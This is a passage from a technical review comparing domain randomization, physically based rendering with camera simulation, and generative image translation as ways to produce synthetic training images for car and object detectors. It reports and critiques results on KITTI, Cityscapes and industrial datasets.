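5. It points a camera at the scene from any compass direction and from 5° to 30° above the horizontal, then turns, tilts and rolls the camera by up to 30° either way. The ground is sometimes visible and sometimes not.
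6. The Unreal game engine renders the cars and distractors, and the program lays the result over another random Flickr photograph. It computes the boxes from the positions of the 3D models.

The program produced 30 images a second, so a set of 100,000 would take less than an hour. During training, the researchers also randomly changed the images' brightness and contrast, added noise, and flipped, cropped and resized them.

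The distractors serve the same purpose as the unlabelled objects that Dwibedi and colleagues pasted into their kitchen scenes. They put rendered edges and strange textures on things that are not cars, and they partly hide some of the cars.

### Results on KITTI

Tremblay and colleagues compared 100,000 of these images with 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI. They trained three detectors on each set: Faster R-CNN; R-FCN, a faster relative of it; and SSD, which predicts boxes in a single pass as YOLO does. They tested the detectors on 500 real KITTI images, counting only easy cars. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

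| Training images | Faster R-CNN | R-FCN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 79.7 | 64.6 | 36.1 |
| Randomized images | 78.1 | 71.5 | 46.3 |

The result is surprising because Virtual KITTI had a large advantage in content. Its streets, traffic and camera positions are copied from KITTI drives, whereas the randomized images have no streets. Even so, the randomized images did clearly better with two detectors and only slightly worse with the third, Faster R-CNN. That small loss doesn't seem to be a firm result. When the researchers started from weights trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with cars and other objects labelled, the randomized images scored 83.7 and Virtual KITTI again scored 79.7.

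There are three reasons to be careful with these numbers. The most important is that the randomized set is larger, which mixes the effect of randomization with the effect of quantity. The researchers argue that their extra images are practically free, which is fair, but it doesn't separate the two effects. Their own curves show that, with a pretrained backbone, accuracy kept rising up to about 10,000 randomized images, far more than the 2,500 Virtual KITTI images in the comparison. The full Virtual KITTI has about 21,000 images, with changes of weather, time of day and camera angle that are themselves a modest kind of randomization.

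They also stopped training when accuracy on the test images levelled off and reported the best result, so they were using the real test images to choose the detector. They did this for both training sets, so it doesn't necessarily favour either, but it probably makes all the scores somewhat too high. A developer with no labelled real images could not choose a detector this way.

Finally, the detectors in the table had backbones pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Unlike in the tabletop tests, pretraining helped considerably, even with a million rendered images. The scores therefore reflect both the randomized images and the features learned from photographs. The researchers kept updating those features during training because freezing them lowered the scores.

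At most confidence thresholds, the detectors trained on randomized images had higher precision than those trained on Virtual KITTI. But at thresholds low enough to find nearly all the cars, they produced more false alarms, a weakness the averages don't show. The researchers suspect that the random scenes lack some of the patterns in real streets, such as rows of parked cars.

### Which kinds of variation helped

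Tremblay and colleagues then left out parts of the procedure, using Faster R-CNN with a smaller backbone and 50,000 images. This setup scored 73.7 with everything included:

| Randomized images | AP |
|---|---|
| Full randomization | 73.7 |
| Same light in every image | 67.6 |
| No random textures on the cars | 69.0 |
| 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 | 71.5 |
| No changes to the images during training | 72.0 |
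| Random lights, but no random brightness or contrast | 73.6 |

Fixing the light cost 6.1 points, more than any other change. Leaving out the distractors cost only about one point.

The effect of light looks inconsistent with Tang and Jia's controlled tests, where fixing the light's position lowered the score by about one point, but they trained their networks to name objects, not to find them. In the randomized car images, the rendered light falls only on the rendered objects, while the photograph behind them has its own light. If the rendered light never changes, every car has the same pattern of shading against backgrounds lit in many ways, and a detector could use this artifact to find the cars. Varying the light would break the link between the shading and the cars. The ablation fits that explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that real cars appear in many kinds of light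 and a detector needs practice with them.

Without random textures, the detector sees the same 36 sets of bodywork thousands of times and may memorise them. Doubling the number of textures raised the detector's score by a further two points. These results are good evidence that variety helps on real images, but they don't show which rendering artifacts, if any, the detector stopped using.

### What the procedure leaves constant

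However much the scene varies, the same engine draws it, so every car has the edges that the Unreal engine gives it and none has sensor grain. Distractors only partly solve this problem. Suppose that, in the two-cue example, distractors give 30% of background patches a hard outline, while 99% of cars still have one. A hard outline then multiplies the odds of a car by 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 instead of 99, which would prevent many false alarms. But the lack of a hard outline still divides the odds by 70 (0.70/0.01), because almost no rendered car lacks one. The real car with the right shape and a soft outline gets odds of 9/70, or a probability of 11%.

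To raise that probability, the developer has to vary the outlines of the cars. The procedure does this only indirectly, by resizing the images and adding noise. It doesn't blur the cars' edges by a random amount, even though Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues had already reported a large benefit from blurring.

Later methods randomize the finished image more thoroughly. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe one called PASTA, which is based on the observation that synthetic images differ less from each other in fine detail than real ones do. It splits an image into waves of different widths, from broad changes in brightness down to the finest grain, and multiplies their strength by random amounts without moving them, so edges and bounding boxes stay in place. Their review reports that this significantly improves detection on real images. PASTA can vary sharpness and grain, which a scene generator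 does not vary. But because it changes the whole image, a car that is sharper than the photograph behind it will usually remain so.

### Keeping the street and randomizing the rest

One objection to randomizing scenes is that it removes useful information along with the artifacts. Suppose a distant car is so small that, from shape alone, its patch of the image is only twice as likely to be a car as background, a probability of 67%. If 90% of real cars have road beneath them but only 20% of background patches do, seeing road beneath the patch multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 9 to 1, and raises the probability to 90%. In randomized images, cars are no more likely than background patches to have road beneath them, so a detector trained on these images learns to ignore the road. It learns to ignore any other randomized cue in the same way, whether or not the cue is an artifact.

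Supporters of random scenes could reply that context can be a shortcut too. A detector that expects cars on roads may miss one that has overturned in a field. But this is a reason to include some unusual scenes in the training set, not to make every scene unusual.

Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, most of whom had also worked on the earlier car study, took the objection seriously. They kept the random draws but made them follow the structure of a street. The probability of generating a particular image is a product of steps:

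p(s) × p(g | s) × ∏ p(cᵢ | g) × ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ) × p(I | s, g, c, o)

The vertical bar means "given". The program first draws a scenario s from about 20, all equally likely, such as a two-lane country road or a six-lane city road with a grass strip. Given the scenario, it draws global settings g, including the road's bends, the number of lanes, the position of the sun, the clouds and the camera angle. These settings determine parallel curves c, one for each lane, pavement, gutter and roadside strip. Each curve gets random colours and surface textures. The program then places objects o along the curves and renders the image I.

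The factor p(oⱼ | cᵢ) distinguishes this method from plain randomization, in which a car's position depends on nothing else in the scene. It makes the choice and position of an object depend on the curve the object belongs to. The program puts vehicles in lanes, pedestrians and cyclists on pavements, and buildings and signs on roadside strips. In each lane, it places one car near the centre, facing along the road, then adds others at random distances with a minimum gap.

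Prakash and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on several synthetic datasets and tested it on all 7,500 or so labelled KITTI images. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, plain copies only | 2,200 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| Virtual KITTI, all versions | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
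| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structured randomization did best at every level of difficulty, and on a smaller test it also beat training on real photographs from BDD100K. It leads every other synthetic set by more than 10 points on moderate and hard cars, but its lead on easy cars is less secure. On a random fifth of the test images, its easy score was 69.6 instead of 77.3, while its moderate and hard scores barely changed.

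Plain randomization does much worse here than in the earlier study. Compared with the plain copies of Virtual KITTI, it does better on easy cars and worse on the others. Compared with all versions of Virtual KITTI, which together are about the same size as the randomized set, it does worse at every difficulty level, by almost 14 points on easy cars and almost 16 on hard ones. The earlier result seems to have depended on testing only easy cars and comparing against the small Virtual KITTI set.

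Scores can be compared within each paper, but not directly between the two. Plain randomization with Faster R-CNN scored 78.1 on easy cars in one and 56.7 in the other. The later paper requires an overlap of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and it also uses different test images, a different backbone, a different collection of 3D models and a quarter as many training images.

Even with 100 times as many images, plain randomization scored lower than structured randomization. On hard cars, plain randomization's score rose from 20.6 with 1,000 images to 25.6 with 100,000. Structured randomization scored 43.7 with 1,000 and levelled off at around 52 from 10,000 onwards.

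### Fewer artifacts or better content?

Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap between plain and structured randomization to the value of context. The results are consistent with that interpretation. The gain from structured randomization is 20.6 points on easy cars, 26.8 on moderate ones and 28.2 on hard ones, so it is larger where cars are small or hidden and give a detector less visual information.

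Structured randomization changes more than the layout. Plain randomization covers the cars with Flickr pictures and puts them in front of a photograph. Structured randomization gives them ordinary car paint in nine standard colours, with some variation in gloss and lightness, and renders the whole street with the same engine. The cars therefore no longer differ from their background in sharpness and grain, and hard outlines appear throughout the image instead of only around the rendered objects. Part of the gain may come from removing this shortcut.

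The pattern across difficulty levels is inconclusive because artifacts could also produce it. A one-pixel outline covers about 6% of a car 100 pixels wide, but about 12% of a car half as wide and half as high. Small cars also have less visible shape, so a detector that depended on outlines should do worst on them.

The ablation has a similar problem. The researchers replaced the rendered surroundings with random photographs to remove context, and the score dropped noticeably. But the photographs also made the cars stand out from their background again, so the missing context may not explain the whole drop. Two cleaner tests, which the published ablation doesn't include, would be to put the cars at random places in front of rendered surroundings, or to keep the street and cover the cars with Flickr pictures.

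The other parts of the ablation suggest that content and appearance both matter. Training on a single type of scene gave 46.0 with only rural roads, 47.7 with only suburbs and 51.9 with only cities, against 52.5 for the full method on hard cars in what appears to be the same test. A variety of streets helps, although city scenes alone did almost as well. Removing the random changes in colour saturation, which do not affect layout, caused the largest loss. The researchers take this as a sign that the surfaces of rendered and real objects differ in ways that matter. Fixing the light at broad daylight mattered less than in the earlier study, perhaps because the same sun now lit both the cars and the street.

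The researchers raised the contrast of every image to 150% of normal instead of randomizing it, and they list contrast among the more important factors. The benefit comes from choosing a good fixed value, perhaps one that suits KITTI, so it doesn't support the argument that variety defeats shortcuts.

A more recent experiment lends some support to the view that content matters more. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) describes inserting vehicles and other objects into driving scenes produced by a generative model. The researchers repeated the training with three different sets of 3D models in the same positions, and the detection scores were nearly identical. They conclude that the objects' visual style hardly matters if the layout stays the same. But all three sets went through the same image-generation process and would have shared most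 of its artifacts, so the experiment is better evidence about which 3D models to use than about how to render them.

### Results with current detectors

Both car studies date from 2018 and used detectors that few developers would choose now. Hofmeijer and colleagues still conclude that variation often improves transfer to real images more than realism does, but they cite two studies for this, the car study by Tremblay and colleagues and one on industrial parts. The most careful recent tests also come from factories.

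In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained current detectors (YOLOv8, YOLO11 and DEIM, a recent relative of DETR) to find 32 kinds of screw, washer, valve and similar parts in real photographs. They rendered sets of 4,000 images with different combinations of random features and trained each configuration six times to tell real effects from chance. Four features helped consistently: coloured lights, light intensities drawn from an exponential scale, random materials on the parts, and a physics simulation that lets the parts fall and settle instead of floating. Their framework reached an mAP of 95.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

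The benefits of varied light and materials agree with the 2018 ablation on cars. The benefit of physical placement agrees with structured randomization, because both replace impossible arrangements with possible ones. The researchers also found that how they varied the scenes could matter more than the number of images. However, a factory is a favourable case because the developer has an exact 3D model of each part, and the test photographs show those same products. A car detector has to recognise cars that are missing from its library of models.

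Context had a much smaller effect in a related study of car-body parts. In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) trained YOLOv8 on 200 synthetic images. With ordinary randomized renders, it scored an mAP of 69.7 on real photographs, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They then used a generative model to give half of the images new backgrounds and pasted the rendered parts back on top. YOLOv8 scored 73.1 when the generative model was asked for unrelated scenes and 73.9 when it was asked for scenes that matched a description of the real factory.

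Most of the improvement came from using generated backgrounds, and only 0.8 points came from matching them to the factory. The researchers trained each version once and caution that these differences may not be statistically significant. The parts are also probably large and distinctive enough to detect without context, unlike a car 25 pixels high at the end of a street.

A recent driving study tests randomization less directly. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to give a single 3D pedestrian many different faces. They added 6,000 of the resulting images to 6,000 real KITTI images and trained YOLOv7 from scratch. Its pedestrian mAP on KITTI rose from 88.0 to 91.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and a similar mixture with BDD100K raised the score on that dataset from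 67.3 to 70.0.

These gains don't show that varied faces help, because the researchers did not compare the varied-face images with an equal number in which every pedestrian has the same face. The benefit could come from the additional scenes and poses, or from training on twice as many images. Randomizing faces also changes little of the image, since the head of a pedestrian 80 pixels high is only about 10 pixels high.

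*Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) randomizes whole driving scenes in the CARLA simulator and reports that a detector trained on them transfers well to KITTI. The detector uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. LiDAR data have no textures, shadows or coloured fringes, so this result provides little evidence about artifacts in camera images.

For cameras, the gap remains large even with a recent detector. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports a test of YOLO26 on images from real roadside cameras. The version trained on about 4,700 CARLA images had an average overlap of 0.538 between its boxes and the true ones. The version trained only on COCO photographs, with no roadside images, real or simulated, reached 0.799. This shows that a newer detector does not by itself make up for simulated training images, though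 the test did not compare randomized scenes with fixed ones.

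## The case for physically realistic rendering and camera simulation

Domain randomization keeps rendering artifacts in the training images and tries to make them uninformative. Developers can instead try not to produce them, since a detector cannot learn an artifact it never sees in training. In the two-cue example, hard outlines harmed the detector because 99% of rendered cars had one but only 10% of real cars did. If the renderer drew edges as a camera records them, about 10% of both rendered cars and rendered background would have a hard outline, so the detector could not use hard outlines to distinguish cars from background.

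The developer would not need to know that outlines were a problem. Randomization helps only with properties that someone thought to vary, while an accurate simulation of light and the camera should get many properties right at once. However, one bad step can spoil the result, since accurate lighting does not fix a crude car model. Tsirikoglou and colleagues list five things that all have to be realistic: the composition of the scene, the shapes of the objects, the light sources, the materials and the optics.

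### What physically based rendering changes

Physically based rendering models how light and materials behave. Developers can fit the reflectance of each material to measurements of real paint or asphalt. A car door's appearance then changes plausibly as the sun moves, whereas a door with a highlight painted into its texture looks right from only one angle.

A path tracer also follows light through several bounces, so a sunny road brightens the underside of a car and a red car tints the kerb beside it. The same calculation produces realistic shadows. Their edges soften with distance from the object casting them because the sun is a disc rather than a point, and the gap under a parked car is dark because little light from the sky reaches it. Averaging many paths per pixel softens the outlines of objects.

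Tsirikoglou and colleagues computed light in high dynamic range, which preserves the difference in brightness between a sunlit wall and a shaded doorway until the virtual camera sets its exposure. For Synscapes, Wrenninge and Unger simulated lens scatter, noise and the sensor's response to brightness. They published the images in two sizes and reran the sensor simulation for the larger one, because enlarging the finished images would have stretched the noise over several pixels.

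### Results with path-traced training images

Tsirikoglou and colleagues tested their images on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The score is mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of each class and averages it over classes. They trained on 25,000 path-traced images, 9,400 SYNTHIA images or about 20,000 GTA V frames, and tested on Cityscapes. They used two networks, DFCN, which started with weights pretrained on photographs, and FRRN, which started from scratch.

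The researchers averaged FRRN's scores over 19 classes, three of which are missing from their own images. Averaging over the other 16 makes the two columns comparable:

| Training images | DFCN, pretrained | FRRN, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| GTA V | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| Path-traced | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Cityscapes | 67.7 | 72.7 |

The path-traced images did best with both networks, although they were still far behind real ones. The GTA V frames did much worse without pretrained weights, and their score for cars fell from 73.5 to 27.3. Tsirikoglou and colleagues conclude that the fine detail in GTA V differs too much from photographs, and that the pretrained weights had been compensating for this. One would expect this result if image-wide artifacts harm the features a network learns. However, SYNTHIA also comes from a game engine, and its score went up without pretrained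 weights. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Synscapes had a larger lead on the same task. A newer network, DeepLab v3+, scored 50.4 on Cityscapes after training on Synscapes, compared with 32.2 for GTA V and 32.7 for SYNTHIA. It scored 76.6 when trained on Cityscapes itself.

The detection results for Synscapes are much weaker. Wrenninge and Unger trained Faster R-CNN to find cars and pedestrians and tested it on 500 KITTI images. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, mAP was 9.2 when trained on Synscapes and 45.6 when trained on KITTI. With a different detector, FastBox, AP at medium difficulty was 53.4 when trained on Synscapes and 89.0 when trained on KITTI. They attribute the gap to the difference between KITTI and Cityscapes, which they had used as the model for Synscapes. That is plausible, but they don't report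 results for a detector trained on real Cityscapes images, which would have been the obvious check.

They also conclude that Synscapes is better than the other synthetic datasets for detection, but they did not train a detector on any of the others. They base the conclusion on a detector trained on KITTI, which scored 20.6 on Synscapes images and 6.1 on GTA V images. This suggests that Synscapes looks more like KITTI, unless the GTA V scenes are harder.

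None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the renderer. Both path-traced datasets have a new scene in every image, while the game frames come from one city, so the gains could come from scene variety as much as from realistic lighting. A clean test would render the same scenes with both a rasterizer and a path tracer. Both research groups leave measuring the separate effects of such choices to future work.

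### Five camera effects

Path-traced images still look too clean without a camera model, and camera effects can change a network's performance more than the scene does. When Wrenninge and Unger tested a Cityscapes-trained network on 24,000 Synscapes images, motion blur and the height of the sun affected its segmentation scores more than any other scene setting they examined.

Developers can add camera effects to images from any renderer. Carlson and colleagues took finished frames from Virtual KITTI and GTA V and applied five effects in the order in which a camera produces them:

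1. For chromatic aberration, they enlarge the green channel slightly and shift the three colour channels relative to each other.
2. For blur, they average each pixel with its neighbours, using weights that fall off with distance (a Gaussian filter).
3. For exposure, they use the curve I = 255 / (1 + e^(−A × S)), where S is the incoming light, I the pixel's brightness and A the contrast. They work backwards from I to S, add a constant to S, and apply the curve again.
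4. For noise, they add one part that depends on brightness and one that does not, following the camera's mosaic of colour filters and its demosaicing.
5. For colour shift, they move all colours in a colour space that separates lightness from hue, to imitate white balance and other processing.

The exposure step shows how a camera loses information. With A = 1, adding 1 to S turns pixels of brightness 200 and 240 into about 232 and 249. The difference falls from 40 to about 18, so an edge between a white car and a bright sky becomes harder to see. The step can't always be reversed, because a pixel already at 255 has no finite S. A simulator that begins with the light avoids this problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe an open-source simulator of this kind for driving scenes in *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*. It computes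 the light that reaches the sensor, then the sensor's output, so a camera designer can measure how a different camera would affect a detector.

Carlson and colleagues drew the strength of each effect at random for each image. They tried progressively wider ranges and kept those that gave the best detection scores while the images still looked realistic. The method is therefore partly randomization, but within limits set by how cameras behave.

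They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images plus one altered copy of each, and tested it on 1,480 KITTI images. The scores are AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training images | Number | Originals only | With camera effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 2,975 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| GTA V | 2,975 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GTA V | 21,000 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
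| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| KITTI | 2,975 | 79.1 | 81.9 |

For both synthetic datasets, detectors trained on 2,975 images with camera effects did better than those trained on 21,000 images without them. The researchers noticed the improvement mainly on small, distant cars and in overexposed images.

Only part of the gain comes from fixing rendering artifacts. The effects also improved training on real images, which already have real blur and noise, by 2.2 points for Cityscapes and 2.8 for KITTI. The gains for equally small synthetic sets were 7.3 and 4.4 points. Perhaps two or three points of the synthetic gain therefore come from more varied training images, and the rest from making up for what the renderer left out.

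Longer training could also explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Every detector went through its training images ten times, so adding an altered copy of each image doubled the amount of training. If that were the main cause, other kinds of altered copies should have helped too. On the full Virtual KITTI, Gaussian noise lowered AP by 1.3 points, and random rotation, scaling, shifting and cropping lowered it by 3.1. An ordinary colour change raised it by 0.8, compared with 4.3 for the camera effects. On GTA V, noise raised AP by 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the camera effects.

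Carlson and colleagues also tested each effect alone on the small sets. On Virtual KITTI, chromatic aberration raised AP by 6.5 points, blur by 5.1, noise and colour shift by 4.0 each, and exposure by 2.8. These gains add up to 22.4 points, but all five effects together raised AP by only 7.3, so much of their benefit must overlap. Chromatic aberration and blur both change how edges look, and blur was also the most useful effect on GTA V. This fits the earlier evidence on outlines, although both effects alter the road as well as the cars.

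### Fitting the camera model to real images

Randomly chosen camera effects can be too strong, too weak or wrongly combined for the camera in the car. In an early attempt to fit these effects, Rozantsev and colleagues tuned their rendered drones to real images, then reused the fitted values for drones in new positions. The fitted values gave an AP of 0.93 for DPM, 0.92 for AdaBoost and 0.89 for the CNN, compared with 0.82, 0.82 and 0.87 for values drawn at random from the same ranges.

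The two older detectors gained about ten points of AP from fitted values, but the neural network gained only two. This supports fitting over randomizing, though less strongly for neural networks, the kind of detector developers use now.

Researchers later applied the idea to driving images. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) describes a network that learns the strength of the same five camera effects from a real dataset and applies them to synthetic images. This reduced the synthetic-to-real gap in detection.

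In *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, Hagn and Grau (2022) estimated the noise in Cityscapes from evenly coloured areas in about ten images, and the chromatic aberration from traffic signs near the edges of ten more. They then put these values into a simple camera model that also included blur, automatic exposure and a brightness curve, and applied it to about 21,800 street scenes from Blender Cycles, a physically based renderer.

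Next, they used an optimization program to adjust the camera values step by step, reducing the difference in scores between two segmentation networks, one trained on the synthetic images and one on Cityscapes. They scored both networks on each Cityscapes validation image and measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which here is the average difference between the two sets of scores after sorting each set. For example, if one network scores 60, 70 and 80 on three images and the other scores 30, 55 and 65, the differences are 30, 15 and 15, so the distance is 20.

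The distance fell from 32.7 to 27.5, and the mean IoU on Cityscapes rose from 40.4 to 47.6. Hagn (2024) reports in his dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, that the first version of the method, published in 2021, improved segmentation by over 7%. These results are good evidence that the camera is a separate source of artifacts, because the images already had physically based lighting.

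The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since Hagn and Grau fitted the camera values to the same validation images they used for scoring. Their method also requires labelled real images and a network trained on them. A developer who has both may want to use the real images for training as well.

### Indirect light in a 2026 factory study

In *The Power of Light* (2026), researchers tried to measure the benefit of indirect light, but for industrial assembly rather than driving. They used 18 synthetic datasets of truck parts and tools, each with about 4,600 path-traced images. They varied the lamp brightness, camera position and surroundings, trained the detector YOLOv12 on each dataset, and tested it on 307 real photographs, 140 of which contained none of the objects. The scores are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

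In the cleanest comparison, a camera viewed the parts from the side against a black background, and the researchers added a white floor outside its view so that only the reflected light changed. Adding the floor raised the score from 62.1 to 63.8 with medium lamps but lowered it from 61.2 to 60.2 with bright lamps. They also report a gain of 5.1 points with dim lamps, but that gain is unreliable because the overall score with the floor, 60.9, doesn't match their scores for the individual parts, which average 66.8.

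A second comparison used a camera looking down at the white floor. Adding a complete virtual factory around the scene gave the light many more surfaces to bounce off without changing the background. The score rose by 0.7 points with medium lamps and fell by 5.3 with bright ones.

The large gains came when the side camera could see the factory. It scored 72.5 with medium lamps and 75.8 with bright ones, 8.7 and 15.6 points higher than with the floor alone. The researchers credit the combination of indirect light and a realistic background but acknowledge that this comparison cannot separate their effects. Since indirect light alone had little effect in the other tests, the background probably accounts for most of the gain. This agrees with the street-scene experiment in which accurate reflections on cars made little difference.

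Exposure had a clearer effect. When the camera pointed straight down in the direction of the lamps, bright light washed out the parts' surfaces, and the score dropped to 35.7, the lowest in the study.

### Invisible differences and lost variety

Images that convince people may still differ from photographs in ways that a network can detect. Hagn and Grau point out that physically based renderers are designed mainly to satisfy human vision. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255 in a real camera and 2.4 in the simulation. No viewer would notice the difference. But a plain 20×20-pixel patch of car paint contains 400 pixels, enough to measure the variance of independent noise to within about 7% (√(2/400)). The two variances are 4 and 5.76, a difference of 44%, so a network could tell them apart from a single patch.

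Training images may not need to look convincing. Rozantsev and colleagues also rendered cars, and acknowledged that some looked unrealistic because paint, glass and tyres all had the same surface properties. Adding the rendered cars to real side views of cars still raised DPM's AP from 16.7 to 38.0, while a rival method that estimated the material of each part of the car reached 33.2.

Supporters of realism can accept both points. A difference that a network can detect is not automatically a shortcut. In a fully rendered street, the car and the road have the same slightly wrong noise, so the noise doesn't show where the car is. A detector that can find cars through noise of 2.4 can probably also find them through noise of 2. The simulation only has to be close enough that the same features work on rendered and real images. It has to be more accurate when a developer pastes rendered cars into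 photographs, because the wrong noise would then show where the cars are.

Realism can also reduce variety. The images of single objects in *The Power of Light* took about 2.5 minutes each. At that speed, one machine would need 43 days to make 25,000 images, while the program that Tremblay and colleagues used for randomized cars could make the same number in 14 minutes. Detailed models also take time to build, and Wrenninge and Unger acknowledge that Synscapes has fewer kinds of car and pedestrian than GTA V. Tsirikoglou and colleagues think their images did poorly on buildings, where GTA V did better, because the images had too little variety.

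A scene's content can also matter more than its realism. Virtual KITTI looks less realistic than GTA V, but it scored 58.3 to GTA V's 49.8 in tests by Carlson and colleagues. They attribute the difference mostly to Virtual KITTI's similarity to KITTI, including its street layout.

But developers can render many different scenes realistically instead of building a single world by hand. Both path-traced driving datasets have a different street in every image, and many machines can render the images in parallel. Tsirikoglou and colleagues estimate that their dataset took at least a thousand times less work than the GTA V city. Developers can also generate some fine variation automatically. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset for recognising traffic signs rather than detecting them, has dirt textures made by a generative network. Camera effects require even less compromise, because developers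 can add them to randomized scenes after rendering, as Carlson and colleagues suggest.

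## The case for repainting rendered images with generative models

Image translation repaints a rendered image with a learned model so that it looks real and its labels stay correct. The rendering engine lays out the scene and supplies exact bounding boxes, and the model, trained on real images, supplies the grain, colours and textures that the engine gets wrong.

Camera simulation includes only the effects that someone has thought to model. Carlson and colleagues added five. A generative model trained on photographs from a particular camera can learn that camera's other effects too, and it can also make surfaces in the scene, such as asphalt and car paint, look more realistic. A perfect translation would make hard outlines useless as a cue, just as perfect rendering would. But the cars would stay where the engine put them, so any content gap would remain.

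### What the engine supplies

A generative model that repaints a frame freely could move or remove the cars, so developers constrain it with information from the renderer. Many engines draw a frame in two passes. The first stores a description of the surface visible at each pixel in layers called G-buffers, and the second uses them to compute the lighting. Developers can copy these layers from a game, much as Johnson-Roberson and colleagues copied the depth and stencil buffers of GTA V. Some methods also use edges, which a simple program can extract from the finished frame.

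| Input | What it records at each pixel | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Distance to the surface | Colours and road markings |
| Normals | Direction the surface faces | Colours and road markings |
| Base colour | The surface's own colour, without light or shadow | Shape |
| Metallic and roughness | How the surface reflects light | Shape and colour |
| Edges | Sharp changes in the frame | Material, and whether an edge is an object or a shadow |

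A white lane marking has the same depth and surface normals as the asphalt around it, so a model needs the base colour to locate it. A grey kerb can have the same base colour as the road, and then only depth and normals show that it is raised.

### Adversarial translation

Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, used G-buffers to make GTA V frames look like photographs from Cityscapes or KITTI. Their method is adversarial, which means that it trains networks against each other:

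1. An encoder network turns the G-buffers into features that describe the geometry, materials and lighting.
2. An enhancement network repaints the rendered frame. Throughout the network, it rescales and shifts the image features by amounts that depend on the G-buffer features, so it can treat glossy paint differently from asphalt.
3. A discriminator, which is itself a group of networks, receives repainted frames and real photographs and learns to tell them apart.
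4. Training adjusts the enhancement network to make the discriminator rate its frames as real. A penalty for large structural differences between the original and repainted frames keeps objects in place.

The method relies on the same shortcut learning that harms detectors. A discriminator picks up any cue that separates photographs from rendered frames. If only the photographs have sensor noise, it soon learns to rate noisy patches as real, and the enhancement network can then lower its error by adding noise, without anyone having to specify what the noise looks like.

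Earlier translators made errors for the same reason. Richter and colleagues show that several of them painted trees in the sky and star-shaped logos at the bottom of GTA V frames. Cityscapes photographs often have trees at the top and the star on the recording car's bonnet at the bottom, while GTA V frames are more likely to have open sky at the top. Suppose trees fill the top of 60% of the photographs and 10% of the game frames. Trees there are then six times as common in photographs as in game frames, so the enhancement network can lower its error by painting some. *REGEN* (2025) also links the artifacts of such translators to differences between the game images and the real datasets.

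Richter and colleagues reduced the problem by training the discriminator on smaller patches, about 7% of the image instead of the usual 30–50%, and by pairing patches with similar content. They used a network trained on photographs to turn each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and matched two patches if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeded 0.5. The discriminator then compares sky with sky and road with road, so it learns less from layout and more from appearance.

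They measured realism as the distance between the network features of repainted and real patches with similar layouts. For fairly high-level features, the distance fell from 56.9 for the original frames to 9.5 with large random patches, 4.3 with small ones and 3.6 with matched ones. In about 50,000 paired comparisons, crowd workers judged the results more realistic than those of every other method tested. Repainting worked best on roads, cars and vegetation, and less well on close-up pedestrians, which are rarer in the real photographs.

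These are measures of realism, and Richter and colleagues did not train a detector on the repainted frames. They also warn that the kernel inception distance, a common realism score, can reward the wrong changes. An image translator could get a perfect score by returning a Cityscapes photograph instead of a repainted game frame, which would make every label wrong.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to real images or videos. To generate a video, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time, usually following a text prompt. It has learned from far more varied footage than a single driving dataset contains, so the developer can ask for fog or night without collecting photographs of either.

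*Cosmos-Transfer1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a video diffusion model with a separate control branch for each kind of input, including a blurred copy of the video, edges, depth and a segmentation mask that marks which pixels belong to each object. NVIDIA trained the branches separately while keeping the main model frozen. During generation, the model adds their outputs to its own features:

features = main features + Σ (weight × branch features)

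The weights can differ between parts of the frame. A developer could preserve a car's shape and colours by using edges and the blurred copy on the car, and let the background vary by using only depth and segmentation there.

Depth and segmentation constrain the result least. In NVIDIA's driving examples, the model left out the solid line in the middle of a road when it had only depth. With only segmentation, it made cars in the same lane face in implausible directions, since a mask gives the outline of a car but not its heading. Using both inputs fixed these faults.

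Traffic lights are harder because depth, edges and segmentation do not record whether a light is red or green. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-Aware Denoising*, found that Cosmos-Transfer1 often painted the wrong colour, and that it and another video model garbled road signs. Their remedy changes the starting point of the generation:

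1. A captioning model writes one prompt that describes the simulated video as it is and another that describes a realistic version.
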